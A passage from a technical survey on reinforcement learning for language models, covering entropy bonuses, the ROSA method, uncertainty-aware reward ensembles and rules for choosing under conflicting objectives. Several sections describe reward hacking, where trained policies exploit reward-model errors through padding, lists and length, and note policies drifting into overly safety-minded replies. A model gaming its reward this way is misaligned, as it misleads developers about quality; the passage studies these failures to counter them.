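The waste also builds up over a long answer. In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that if a fraction ε of the probability goes to invalid tokens at each step, the chance of writing *T* tokens without an invalid one is (1 − ε)^*T*. If ε is 0.001, that chance is 60% for 512 tokens and 0.03% for 8,192. This overstates the damage, since a model can often recover from a bad token, but their experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B followed the same pattern. On mathematics problems, a small entropy bonus helped when the limit was 512 tokens, but every weight they tried made results worse at 4,096 tokens and above. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number, a weight of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 points with a limit of 32 tokens. With a limit of 512, it wiped out the 64%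 accuracy the model reached without a bonus.

Shen's theory includes both effects. It bounds how far a trained policy can fall short of the best one, and the part of the bound due to the bonus is

$$\alpha H \ln \frac{|A|}{|A^*|^{1/H}}$$

where *H* is here the maximum length of the response, |*A*| is the size of the vocabulary and |*A*\*| is the number of best responses. With 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 150,000, a single best response and α = 0.001, it comes to 11.9. If the only reward is 1 for a right answer, no policy can fall short by more than 1, so at that point the bound guarantees nothing. In a test with 100,000 possible actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were best, but not when only 5 or 1 were.

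*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) traces the problem to the slope of the entropy function. Raising a token's probability *p* changes the entropy at a rate of −(1 + ln *p*). This rate is −0.31 when *p* is one half and 17.4 when *p* is one in a hundred million, so the entropy bonus favours tokens that the model has learned to avoid.

### Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens

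All the repairs stop rewarding the model for choosing tokens that make no sense. Shen's method, AEnt, keeps only the most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and computes the entropy of the resulting distribution. It also adjusts α during training, raising it when this clamped entropy falls below a lower limit and reducing it when the entropy rises above an upper limit. AEnt beat ordinary GRPO and GRPO with a plain entropy bonus on several mathematics benchmarks.

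Huang and colleagues restrict the bonus in a similar way. One version of TRE spreads probability between only the two most probable tokens. The other uses the smallest set of tokens that covers 99% of the probability, so the bonus drops to zero when a single token reaches that threshold. Both versions outperform training with no bonus or with a plain entropy bonus.

SIREN further restricts the bonus by applying it only where the model is most undecided, often at words like "then" that determine where the reasoning goes next. It also targets the level of entropy at the start of training instead of as much entropy as possible. SIREN beats the plain bonus by 5.4 points in majority voting, but this lead is less reliable than its size suggests. Two of the five problem sets have only 30 problems each, and five extra right answers across those two sets account for 3.3 of the points. The lead in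 average accuracy is 1.6 points.

*Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that several studies found minimal or ambiguous benefits from plain entropy bonuses, and that the bonuses' effect on text quality and training stability is still unclear. Most of the detailed experiments used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and mathematics problems with one right answer.

All of the repairs spread probability over plausible words rather than over goals, so they leave a further problem unsolved for underspecified instructions. A model that splits its first word evenly between "Deleting" and "Removing" earns the full entropy bonus for two tokens, even though both words express the same reading of the instruction.

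### ROSA: scoring a set of responses against several rewards

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the uncertainty itself. Their method, ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), replaces the single reward function with a probability distribution ρ over reward functions. It draws *n* responses independently from the policy and gives the whole set the score of its best member:

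$$J_{\mathrm{ROSA}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \rho}\Big[\max_i R(y_i)\Big]$$

Suppose an instruction has two readings, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Response A is worth 1 under the first reading and 0 under the second, B is the reverse, and C is worth 0 under both.

Expected reward is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, so ordinary training puts all the probability on A. An entropy bonus with coefficient α produces a 60:40 ratio between A and B when *e*^(0.2/α) = 1.5, which gives α ≈ 0.49. The three responses then have weights of 3.375, 2.25 and 1, so C gets 15% of the probability.

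Under ROSA with two samples, let *p* be the probability of A and *q* that of B. A pair contains at least one A with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², so the objective is

$$0.6\,\big[1-(1-p)^2\big] + 0.4\,\big[1-(1-q)^2\big]$$

Moving probability from C to A or B always raises this, so *q* = 1 − *p*. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1.2(1 − *p*) = 0.8*p*, so *p* = 0.6. The policy gives A 60% of the time, B 40% of the time, and never gives C.

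| Training | A | B | C | Expected reward of one response | Expected best of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Entropy bonus, α ≈ 0.49 | 51% | 34% | 15% | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| ROSA, two samples | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.52 | 0.76 |

A KL penalty can also keep the policy away from C if the reference policy already avoids it. If the reference gave A and B 49.5% each and C 1%, then with a penalty of β ≈ 0.49 the policy would choose C 0.4% of the time.

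ROSA's training rule produces this variety. For each reward function, it credits a response only for how much that response raises the best score in its set. If the policy samples A and B, A gets credit under the first reading and B under the second. If it samples A twice, ordinary training would reward both copies, but ROSA's rule rewards neither, because removing one would leave the best score unchanged.

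The policy matches the posterior exactly only when there are two readings and two samples. GX-Chen and colleagues give a general formula for the case where each reading has its own single right response. For the shared drive's unrounded probabilities of 2/5, 1/3 and 4/15, the formula gives policy probabilities of 0.46, 0.35 and 0.19 with two samples, and 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26 with three. Larger sets of samples make the policy even more uniform.

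### When a mixed policy is useful

According to the paper's abstract, ROSA's diversity doesn't reduce expected reward. That holds when the readings are equally probable, because every mix of A and B then earns the same. In the 60:40 case, an agent that gives one response earns less by mixing: ROSA's policy earns 0.52, while always choosing A earns 0.60. Mixing helps when the user sees several responses and can take the best, as with drafts of an email. Even then, an agent that could choose two responses together would offer one A and one B and satisfy every user. ROSA has to randomise because it draws its responses independently.

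Scoring a set by its best member also ignores the harm that the others might do. In the folder example without a recycle bin, a wrong deletion is worth −100. ROSA with two samples would still sample deletion with probability 0.12, because a pair that contains one of each action always includes the right one. This scoring is sensible if the user chooses between two proposals. If the agent carries out a single sampled action, it has a 12% chance of permanently deleting the reports, and its expected reward is 3.4, compared with 6.25 for always archiving.

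### ROSA in language-model training

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested ROSA on a small model that writes only whole numbers. One reward function favoured numbers with the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and the other favoured numbers with the opposite parity. The two rewards cancel exactly, so the model learned nothing from ordinary training, and adding a bonus for diverse answers didn't help. With ROSA, the model produced both kinds of answer, each about half the time.

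They then trained a language model on mathematics problems with four reward functions, each requiring a correct answer in a different length range. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced answers in all four ranges with the same overall accuracy. Of the experiments, this one is closest to an underspecified request, since a user who asks for a solution may not say whether they want a short answer or a full explanation.

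In the last experiment, eight judges scored the answers of a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. Each judge rewarded answers that matched its own target, but only six, three or one of the eight had the right target, depending on the run, and the model did not know which. ROSA coped better with the bad judges than ordinary training and two methods that lower the reward when judges disagree. It also did better on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems it had not trained on. The AIME results use pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of *k* answers is right. This measure suits ROSA, which trains a model to make the best of several answers good, but it is less informative about an agent that has only one attempt.

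ROSA needs more information than an entropy bonus does, because someone has to supply the distribution over reward functions. In these experiments, the researchers wrote the reward functions or built the panel of judges themselves. An agent could in principle use its posterior over readings of the instruction as this distribution, such as REVOIR's weighted list of what the user might want. A language model would then score each response under each reading. GX-Chen and colleagues did not try this. They also analyse only single responses to a prompt, so they do not show how ROSA would work for an agent that takes many steps and can ask questions.

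## Adjusting a learned reward for its uncertainty

A correction for uncertainty, unlike a KL penalty, lowers the reward only where the reward model is unsure. To apply it, developers need a reward model that gives a range of plausible scores for each response, and a rule that turns this range into a single number for training, called the effective reward.

### Reward models that output a distribution

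The most common method is an ensemble, a set of reward models that each score the same response. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies on identical data with different random seeds. If the copies score a response at 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2.3. Five full models take about five times as much compute as one, so some developers have the models share most of their network. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten scoring heads on one network, with only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. The heads still gave different scores to the same responses, but because they all use the same features, those differences can't reflect anything the features leave out.

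A Bayesian last layer is cheaper still. It keeps one network and puts a posterior over the weights θ that turn the network's features *z* into a reward θᵀ*z*. In the version that *RewardUQ* (2026) tests, the standard deviation of the reward is

$$u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top$$

The sum runs over the training comparisons, where *z*⁺ is for the preferred response and *z*⁻ is for the other, and λ sets the strength of the prior. *H* is large in directions where the compared responses differed a lot. Suppose the only features are length and politeness, and *H* is diagonal, with 100 for length and 1 for politeness. One unit of length then contributes a standard deviation of 0.1 to the reward, and one unit of politeness contributes 1. The method assumes the features are correct, so it doesn't account for any error in them.

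A reward model can also predict a distribution over rewards directly. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) have the network output a mean and a standard deviation for each response, and average the Bradley–Terry probability over both responses' distributions. Training then tends to widen the distributions for pairs the model gets wrong and narrow them for pairs it gets right. This takes about as much compute as a single reward model, but the training objective does not require a wide distribution for a response unlike any in the data.

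In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build the reward from factors. They use one set of numbers for how strongly a response shows each factor and another for how much each factor counts. All these numbers are uncertain and can't be negative, and their priors push most of them towards zero. This is meant to leave misleading factors, such as length, with almost no weight.

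*RewardUQ* compared four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty: two kinds of ensemble, a Bayesian last layer, and a method that switches off random parts of the network. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but fell behind an ensemble of small heads on one dataset. The size of the underlying network, and whether it had already been trained as a reward model, mattered more than the choice of method.

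The reward models in an ensemble also need a common zero point. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between scores, so one reward model may score two responses at 2 and 1 while another scores them at 12 and 11. Both pairs of scores imply the same preference, but a rule that takes the lowest score would always use the first model's. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix this by penalising the squared sum of each pair's scores during training, which pulls the scores towards zero.

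### Errors that every member shares

Averaging removes errors that the members make independently. Suppose the errors of *J* reward models have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error and the expected disagreement between members:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

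With a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above two. In an audit of real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four were equivalent to about 1.5. The second formula is more worrying. As correlation rises, the models disagree less, so the ensemble looks more certain while its average becomes less reliable.

They also prove that an error shared by all the reward models can't be detected from their scores alone. If five reward models all give a padded answer 8, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 3, with every model adding 5 points for length. The scores are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires outside evidence, such as an answer that can be checked, and noise in that evidence looks just like a shared error. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), training on an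 ensemble with a shared bias converges to the best policy for the average reward, which still contains the bias.

Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors in practice. When they trained an assistant on an ensemble's average score, about half of its answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length, while other summaries, trained for factual accuracy, became shorter and dropped numbers. Every member of the ensemble gave higher scores to these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning moves responses far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

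### Deriving a cautious effective reward

Let *p*(*r*) be the reward model's distribution for one response. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who replaces *p* with a worse distribution *Q* but pays for moving away from *p*:

$$r_{\text{cautious}} = \min_Q \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \big\}$$

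A small η makes the adversary's changes cheap and the result more cautious. To find the minimum, define

$$Q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\eta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\eta}\big]$$

Taking logarithms gives *r* = η ln *p*(*r*) − η ln *Q*\*(*r*) − η ln *Z*. With this substitution, the expression in braces becomes −η ln *Z* + η *D*_KL(*Q* ‖ *Q*\*). The divergence is zero when *Q* equals *Q*\* and positive otherwise, so

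$$r_{\text{cautious}} = -\eta \ln \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\eta}\big]$$

The cautious reward is never higher than the mean. Training uses the cautious reward in place of *r*, still with a KL penalty weighted by β, so the best policy is proportional to π_ref(*y*) *e*^(*r*_cautious(*y*)/β). The weight η sets how cautious the agent is about the reward, while β sets how closely it keeps to the reference policy. Hahami and colleagues set the two weights equal for simplicity but say that they need not be.

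### Averages, minimums and variance penalties

Write μ and σ² for the mean and variance of *p*, and κ₃ for its third central moment, which is negative if the distribution has a long tail of low rewards. Expanding the formula gives

$$r_{\text{cautious}} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\eta^2} - \dots$$

For a Gaussian distribution, every term after the variance term is zero. Hahami and colleagues show that the three rules Coste and colleagues had proposed for combining an ensemble's scores all follow from this formula.

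| Rule | Effective reward | When it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Average | μ | η becomes very large |
| Worst case | The lowest score | η approaches 0 |
| Variance penalty | μ − λσ² | *p* is Gaussian and λ = 1/(2η) |

The worst-case rule works like the planner in inverse reward design, which judged each plan by the least favourable of the sampled rewards.

The table also shows why tying η to β is a strong assumption. In their best-of-*n* tests, Coste and colleagues used a variance penalty of λ = 0.5, which corresponds to η = 1. Their KL penalty in reinforcement learning was often 0.01, and setting η to the same value would have raised λ to 50. With the weights tied, a developer who raises β to keep the policy closer to the reference also lowers λ, and so becomes less cautious about the reward.

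### Optimism, and why expected reward uses the mean

The formula has an optimistic mirror image, which is never lower than the mean:

$$r_{\text{optimistic}} = \eta \ln \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\eta}\big]$$

If *p* is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the adjusted reward is μ + σ²/(2η). Hahami and colleagues derive the general formula from a probabilistic reading of control, in which a response with reward *r* is "optimal" with probability *e*^(*r*/η), after shifting all rewards so that the highest possible one is 0. If the reward is uncertain, the probability of being optimal is the average of *e*^(*r*/η) over *p*. Taking the logarithm of that average and multiplying by η converts it back into a reward and gives the formula. High rewards dominate the average because the exponential grows so fast.

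They call this the Bayes-optimal use of an uncertain reward under that assumption. An agent that simply maximises expected reward should not do this, because it adds up π(*y*) times the expected reward of *y*, so only the mean of each distribution matters, with or without a KL penalty. Optimism is also useful for gathering data, where trying uncertain responses can be worthwhile because of what the agent learns from them.

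An agent that maximises expected reward would have no reason for caution if its posterior were exactly right. But real reward models have errors, and choosing the highest-scoring of many responses favours those the model overrates. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors have no heavier tails than a Gaussian, the score of the best of *K* responses exceeds its true quality by at most √(2*v* ln *K*) on average, leaving aside any constant offset for the prompt. Here *v* is the variance of the ensemble's average error or, for non-Gaussian errors, a bound that plays the same role. With *v* = 1, the limit is 2.6 for 32 responses and 3.5 for 512. Caution makes sense as a correction for this effect, or because bad outcomes matter more than the average reflects.

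### A risky response and a safe one

Suppose a risky response is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2, and a safe alternative is certainly worth 3. The risky response has a mean of 6 and a variance of 64.

| η | Cautious | Gaussian shortcut, μ − σ²/(2η) | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.67 | 5.68 | 6.31 |
| 10 | 1.77 | 2.80 | 8.10 |
| 1 | −8.39 | −26.00 | 9.78 |

The agent that maximises expected reward and the optimistic agent both take the risk. The cautious agent chooses the safe response once η falls below about 13.5. At η = 10, the imaginary adversary raises the probability of the bad outcome from 20% to 65%.

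The Gaussian shortcut can overestimate or underestimate a response's value. At η = 12, it gives the risky response a value of 3.33, high enough to accept, while the exact formula gives 2.56, too low to accept. At η = 1, the shortcut gives −26, although the response can't be worth less than −10.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut for small ensembles. The exact formula tends to give too high a value when computed from only a few scores, and a single very low score can dominate it. But the variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% of the true value for five members and Gaussian scores.

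That recommendation fits underspecified instructions poorly, because a few distinct readings produce separate clusters of rewards rather than a bell curve. In the folder example without a recycle bin, deleting was the best choice only if the agent was more than about 96% sure that the user wanted deletion. Under the exact cautious formula with η = 10, the agent would have to be about 99.999% sure. That threshold is sensible if the files are irreplaceable, but it would make the agent refuse many reasonable requests. Hahami and colleagues did not test their formula in training.

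### Early experiments with ensembles

Coste and colleagues tested simpler rules, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the "gold" reward that stood in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, and in some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. Over-optimisation is occurring when the gold score starts to fall while the smaller model's score keeps rising.

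The first tests used best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and returns the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The tests found no over-optimisation with the worst-case and variance-penalty rules, but they did find it with plain averaging when labels were noisy.

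In reinforcement learning with PPO, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 to them eliminated it with almost no loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a KL penalty of 0.2, and the resulting policy was noticeably worse. So caution about the reward and a penalty on distance from the reference policy seem to work better together.

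Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results using human comparisons. They trained five language models from scratch with different seeds and made five reward models from each. Reward models made from the same language model shared more errors than those made from different ones. They then sampled several summaries and picked the one with the highest average score across the ensemble. The table shows how often a larger reward model rated that summary above the starting model's.

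| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models from one original network | 87.3% |
| Five models from different original networks | 90.0% |

The source of the ensemble members mattered more than the rule for combining them. Averaging usually performed best or nearly best, and taking the minimum did worse overall. Training five language models from scratch is far too expensive for most developers of large models.

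### Results from 2025 and 2026

Sun and colleagues subtracted their uncertainty estimate from the reward during PPO training with Llama-3.1-8B reward models. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate peaked around step 600 and then fell, partly because the policy gave overly safety-minded replies. With the penalty, the win rate rose for longer and peaked higher than with any comparison method, including ensembles.

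However, their measure of uncertainty is the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other recent responses, so a response with an absurdly high score can count as more certain than a typical one. If all the standard deviations are 1, two distributions with the same mean overlap completely, while two with means 4 points apart have an overlap of only 0.14. This is a weakness because the penalty is most important for responses with absurdly high scores. Comparing only with recent responses helps somewhat, because once the policy often repeats a trick, the reward distributions of those responses overlap with one another, which raises their measured uncertainty.

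*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measures how unusual a response is. A small network is trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and its prediction error is used as a penalty, since the error should be larger for unfamiliar responses. Unlike disagreement between reward models, this error can be high even when every reward model would make the same mistake. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when a small Llama model generated 512 candidates per question. The network was trained only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

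| Choosing the answer by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with the penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| The penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three sets, but on the two unfamiliar ones it worked best with no reward model, which meant picking the most typical answer and ignoring the score. The results therefore show how badly a weak reward model can fail under heavy selection, but they are weaker evidence of how much the penalty would improve a good one.

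Afrin and Shihab compared ways of combining five reward models on 120 mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers each. Only 41% of the problems had a correct candidate, which made the test hard for any method. Using the best single model selected a correct answer for 9 problems, and averaging the models' scores did so for 12. Taking the minimum score and penalizing uncertainty each did so for 13. Ensembles were better at reducing inflated scores than at finding better answers.

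Duan and colleagues report the largest gains. With 40,000 training comparisons, their sparse reward model predicted human choices with 74.2% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. On a test set where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. In best-of-*n* tests, the sparse model's scores stayed consistent with a gold reward model's as selection became stronger, while an ordinary reward model's did not.

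The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker than the paper suggests. It reports that PPO with the new reward model raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 62.8% to 75.0% for one Llama model and from 55.7% to 62.3% for another. But its listed scores for the models before PPO average 67.5% and 62.1%, so the gains are about 7.5 points and 0.2 points. Several competing methods did better on the second model. Almost all the gain on the first model comes from two benchmarks, including a 39-point rise on trivia questions. PPO on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so the rise may have more to do with how it presents its answers.

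Two human experts compared 50 pairs of responses blind and, on average, preferred the trained model's response in 51% of cases and the original model's in 31%. This compares the model only with its version before training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward model. The paper's reward formula also doesn't subtract anything for uncertainty, so any improvement is better evidence for sparse factors than for caution.

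### Calibration

How well a penalty works depends on the quality of the uncertainty estimate it uses. A reward model is calibrated if, for example, people prefer a response 70% of the time when the model gives it a 70% chance of being preferred. All the methods in *RewardUQ* came within 10 percentage points of perfect calibration on average. But *RewardUQ* tested them on a fixed set of responses and did not measure calibration after a policy had been trained against the reward model, when calibration matters most.

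Good calibration on preferences also doesn't guarantee a useful penalty, because the variance has to be larger where the reward model's errors are larger. Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Developers can correct a uniform mistake by tuning λ. For example, if every standard deviation is half what it should be, the variances are a quarter of their proper size, and multiplying λ by four corrects the penalty. But no choice of λ will correct it where the ensemble's members share an error and the variance is close to zero.

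Hahami and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training labels, which are the same whether a judge is 51% or 99% sure that A is better. They suggest collecting the judges' confidence and training with a score that rewards accurate probabilities.

### Disagreement between models and ambiguity in the request

Even a well-calibrated ensemble may fail to detect that a request is ambiguous. If 75% of annotators take "clear out the old reports" to mean deletion and the rest prefer an archive, then with enough data every member of the ensemble learns the same reward difference, ln 3 or about 1.1, because that difference predicts a 75% preference. The variance penalty is then zero, although a quarter of users would be unhappy with the deletion. Conversely, a clear request about an unfamiliar subject can produce high disagreement. More comparisons would resolve disagreement between the models,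 but only the user can say which reading of an ambiguous request they meant.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that human annotators disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of the pairs in one set of comparisons and 24% in another, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. In samples of the disputed pairs, an underspecified request was a cause in 20% and 22% of cases. For example, given the request "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt. Disagreement about length was about twice as common, so most disputes came from differences in taste rather than different readings of the request.

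Ordinary reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even if training used every annotator's label. Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models to predict the whole distribution of annotators' opinions. These were better than standard reward models at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, with an area under the ROC curve 0.16 higher (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Sun and colleagues ran a simpler test on their model by reversing more and more of the training labels. Its uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell, as it should, because labels that are nearly all reversed are consistent again. The uncertainty of the ensemble they tested did not follow this pattern.

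Developers could therefore treat the two kinds of uncertainty separately. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives model uncertainty and annotator disagreement separate weights in the penalty, though its annotators were simulated. Disagreement between models could call for caution or more training data, while disagreement between people could perhaps prompt the agent to ask a question. However, Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges often pick a clear winner when people are divided, and give lower scores to systems that ask for clarification.

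There is little direct evidence on how closely a reward model's uncertainty follows ambiguity in requests. The nearest evidence comes from image classification, where *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55 between a single model's uncertainty and disagreement among people. It recommends checking this correlation on data with several human labels per item before relying on it.

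## Choosing when objectives conflict

An agent can know what everyone involved wants and still be unable to satisfy all of it. A traveller who asks for a flight may want it to be cheap and restful, without saying how much extra they would pay to sleep. The company's system prompt may limit the agent to economy fares while the traveller asks for business class. Two colleagues who have to travel together may disagree about which flight is better.

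These conflicts differ in what would resolve them. The traveller has a trade-off in mind, or could form one, so the agent can ask about it. The dispute over fares is about authority. Even if the agent is certain what the company and the traveller each want, it still has to decide whose instruction to follow. If the colleagues have both described their wishes accurately, there is no single true reward for the agent to discover.

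A posterior settles none of these cases by itself, because the agent also needs a rule for combining the rewards.

### Three flights

Suppose the agent scores each flight from 0 to 10 for price and for rest. It assigns probability 0.6 to the traveller giving price a weight of 0.9 and rest 0.1 (the "price reading"), and probability 0.4 to the traveller giving price a weight of 0.3 and rest 0.7 (the "rest reading").

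| Flight | Price, rest | Reward under price reading | Reward under rest reading | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 9 | 3 | 6.6 | 3 |
| B | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| C | 0, 10 | 1 | 7 | 3.4 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the average reward will book A, while one that maximises the worst-case reward will book B. Asking the traveller would raise the expected reward to 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.2, so asking is worth up to 1.6. If the traveller can't be reached, or if the two readings come from different people, the agent has to choose a rule.

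The classic argument for averaging is von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem, which *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) sets out. If a person's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, they act as if maximising the expected value of a single number. One condition, independence, is that mixing two gambles with the same third outcome should not reverse the preference between them. Averaging also works well over many bookings for one traveller, because gains on some trips make up for losses on others.

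This argument is weaker when the readings reflect different people's preferences. If 60% of a company's staff care mostly about price, an agent that always books A gives the other 40% a reward of 3. Averaging is also poor at finding compromises. B's reward is halfway between A's and C's under each reading, so its average can never be higher than both of theirs, whatever the probabilities.

### Comparing rewards on different scales

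Multiplying every reward under the rest reading by ten turns 3, 5 and 7 into 30, 50 and 70. A traveller with these rewards would make all the same choices as before, but the averages become 17.4 for A, 23 for B and 28.6 for C, so the agent books C. The three flights tie when the multiplier is 3, and above that the agent chooses C. The rescaling also changes the worst-case choice, because the lowest reward for A rises to 9 and the cautious agent switches from B to A.

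Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, ran into this problem with agents that divide their belief among several moral theories. If one theory counts in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", the one with the bigger numbers gets undue weight. They propose averaging only the theories whose rewards are comparable, and letting the rest vote with an influence that depends on their probability and not on their scale. In variance voting, the agent centres each theory's rewards on their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. For a single decision, the score of action *a* is

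$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_i P(R_i)\,\frac{R_i(a) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Another option is to multiply the rewards instead of adding them, after raising each to the power of its probability. Economists call the unweighted product Nash welfare, and *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that it does not depend on scale.

| Rule | Original rewards | Rest reading × 10 |
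|---|---|---|
| Highest average | A | C |
| Best worst case | B | A |
| Variance voting | A | A |
| Highest weighted product | A | A |

The last two rules also have problems. Subtracting 2 from every reward under the rest reading also leaves that traveller's preferences unchanged, but it makes B the flight with the highest product. Variance voting depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the agent finds a fourth flight that is as restful as C but far more expensive, with scores of −10 and 10. C is better under both readings, so nobody would book the fourth flight. Yet adding it to the list spreads out the rewards under the price reading, which reduces that reading's influence, and the agent switches from A to C.

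Ecoffet and Lehman connect such problems to Arrow's theorem, which shows that a deterministic voting system must be a dictatorship if it always respects unanimous preferences and never lets an irrelevant option change the result. They also tried giving each theory an equal budget of votes to use over time. Irrelevant options affected the results less, but an action that no theory ranks first, such as booking B, may never win, even if it is a good compromise.

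Equalising the scales can also discard information about how serious an error is. In the folder example without a recycle bin, the "archive" reading had a far wider range of rewards because a wrong deletion was irreversible. Variance voting removes that difference in range, so the readings are weighted only by their probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25, and the agent permanently deletes the reports. An agent may make the same mistake if a language model scores every action from 0 to 10 under each reading, because the scale cannot record that one error is ten times as bad as another.

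For a single traveller, the agent can often find a common unit by asking how much extra they would pay for a restful flight. Comparing rewards between people is harder, but *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* gives a practical reason to equalise their scales anyway, since otherwise someone who reported enormous rewards for everything would get everything.

### Worst cases and tail risk

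Worst-case choice doesn't require probabilities, and it makes sense when one mistake would be a disaster. But a single far-fetched reading can determine the decision. If the agent added a reading with a one-in-a-thousand probability, under which B was worth 0 and A was worth 3, it would no longer choose B.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, offer a middle course. Their method, BROIL, takes a posterior over reward functions and chooses the policy that maximises

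$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\rho(\pi, R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}[\rho(\pi, R)]$$

Here ρ(π, *R*) is the expected return of policy π if *R* is the true reward function. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average return over the worst part of the posterior, such as the worst 5%. When λ is 1, the agent considers the average return over the whole posterior, and when λ is 0, it considers only the average over the worst part.

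With two readings and a 5% tail, the tail contains only the worse reading. B is worth 5 whatever λ is, while A is worth 6.6λ + 3(1 − λ), so the agent books A only if λ is above 0.56. A larger tail makes the agent less cautious. At λ = 0, it books A if the tail covers more than 60% of the posterior.

BROIL's first test involved a machine that wears out over time. Replacing its parts was expensive, while doing nothing was usually cheap but had a growing chance of a very high cost. An agent that maximised average return never replaced the parts. One that considered only the worst 1% always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes earlier. Agents that balanced these two objectives gave up a little average return for a much smaller risk of a very bad result.

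In another test, an agent watched one demonstration on a grid of white and red squares. The demonstrator stayed on white, so the penalty for red was unclear. An agent that considered only its own returns in the tail still took a shortcut across a red square, because white squares might carry a penalty too. When Brown and colleagues measured returns relative to the demonstrator's, the most cautious agent avoided red entirely. As with inverse reward design, the reference point changes what counts as cautious. If the agent judges each flight by its worst loss relative to the one this traveller took last time, it will book that same flight again, whether it was A, B or C.

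Optimizing for tail risk doesn't solve the problem of scales or protect against a reading missing from the posterior. It can also dilute a rare danger, because a disastrous reading with a probability of 0.1% makes up only a fiftieth of a 5% tail. Computing a policy is manageable. Brown and colleagues turned the problem into a linear program and solved it for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the approach to continuous states and actions. Getting a good posterior often takes more computation than finding the policy.

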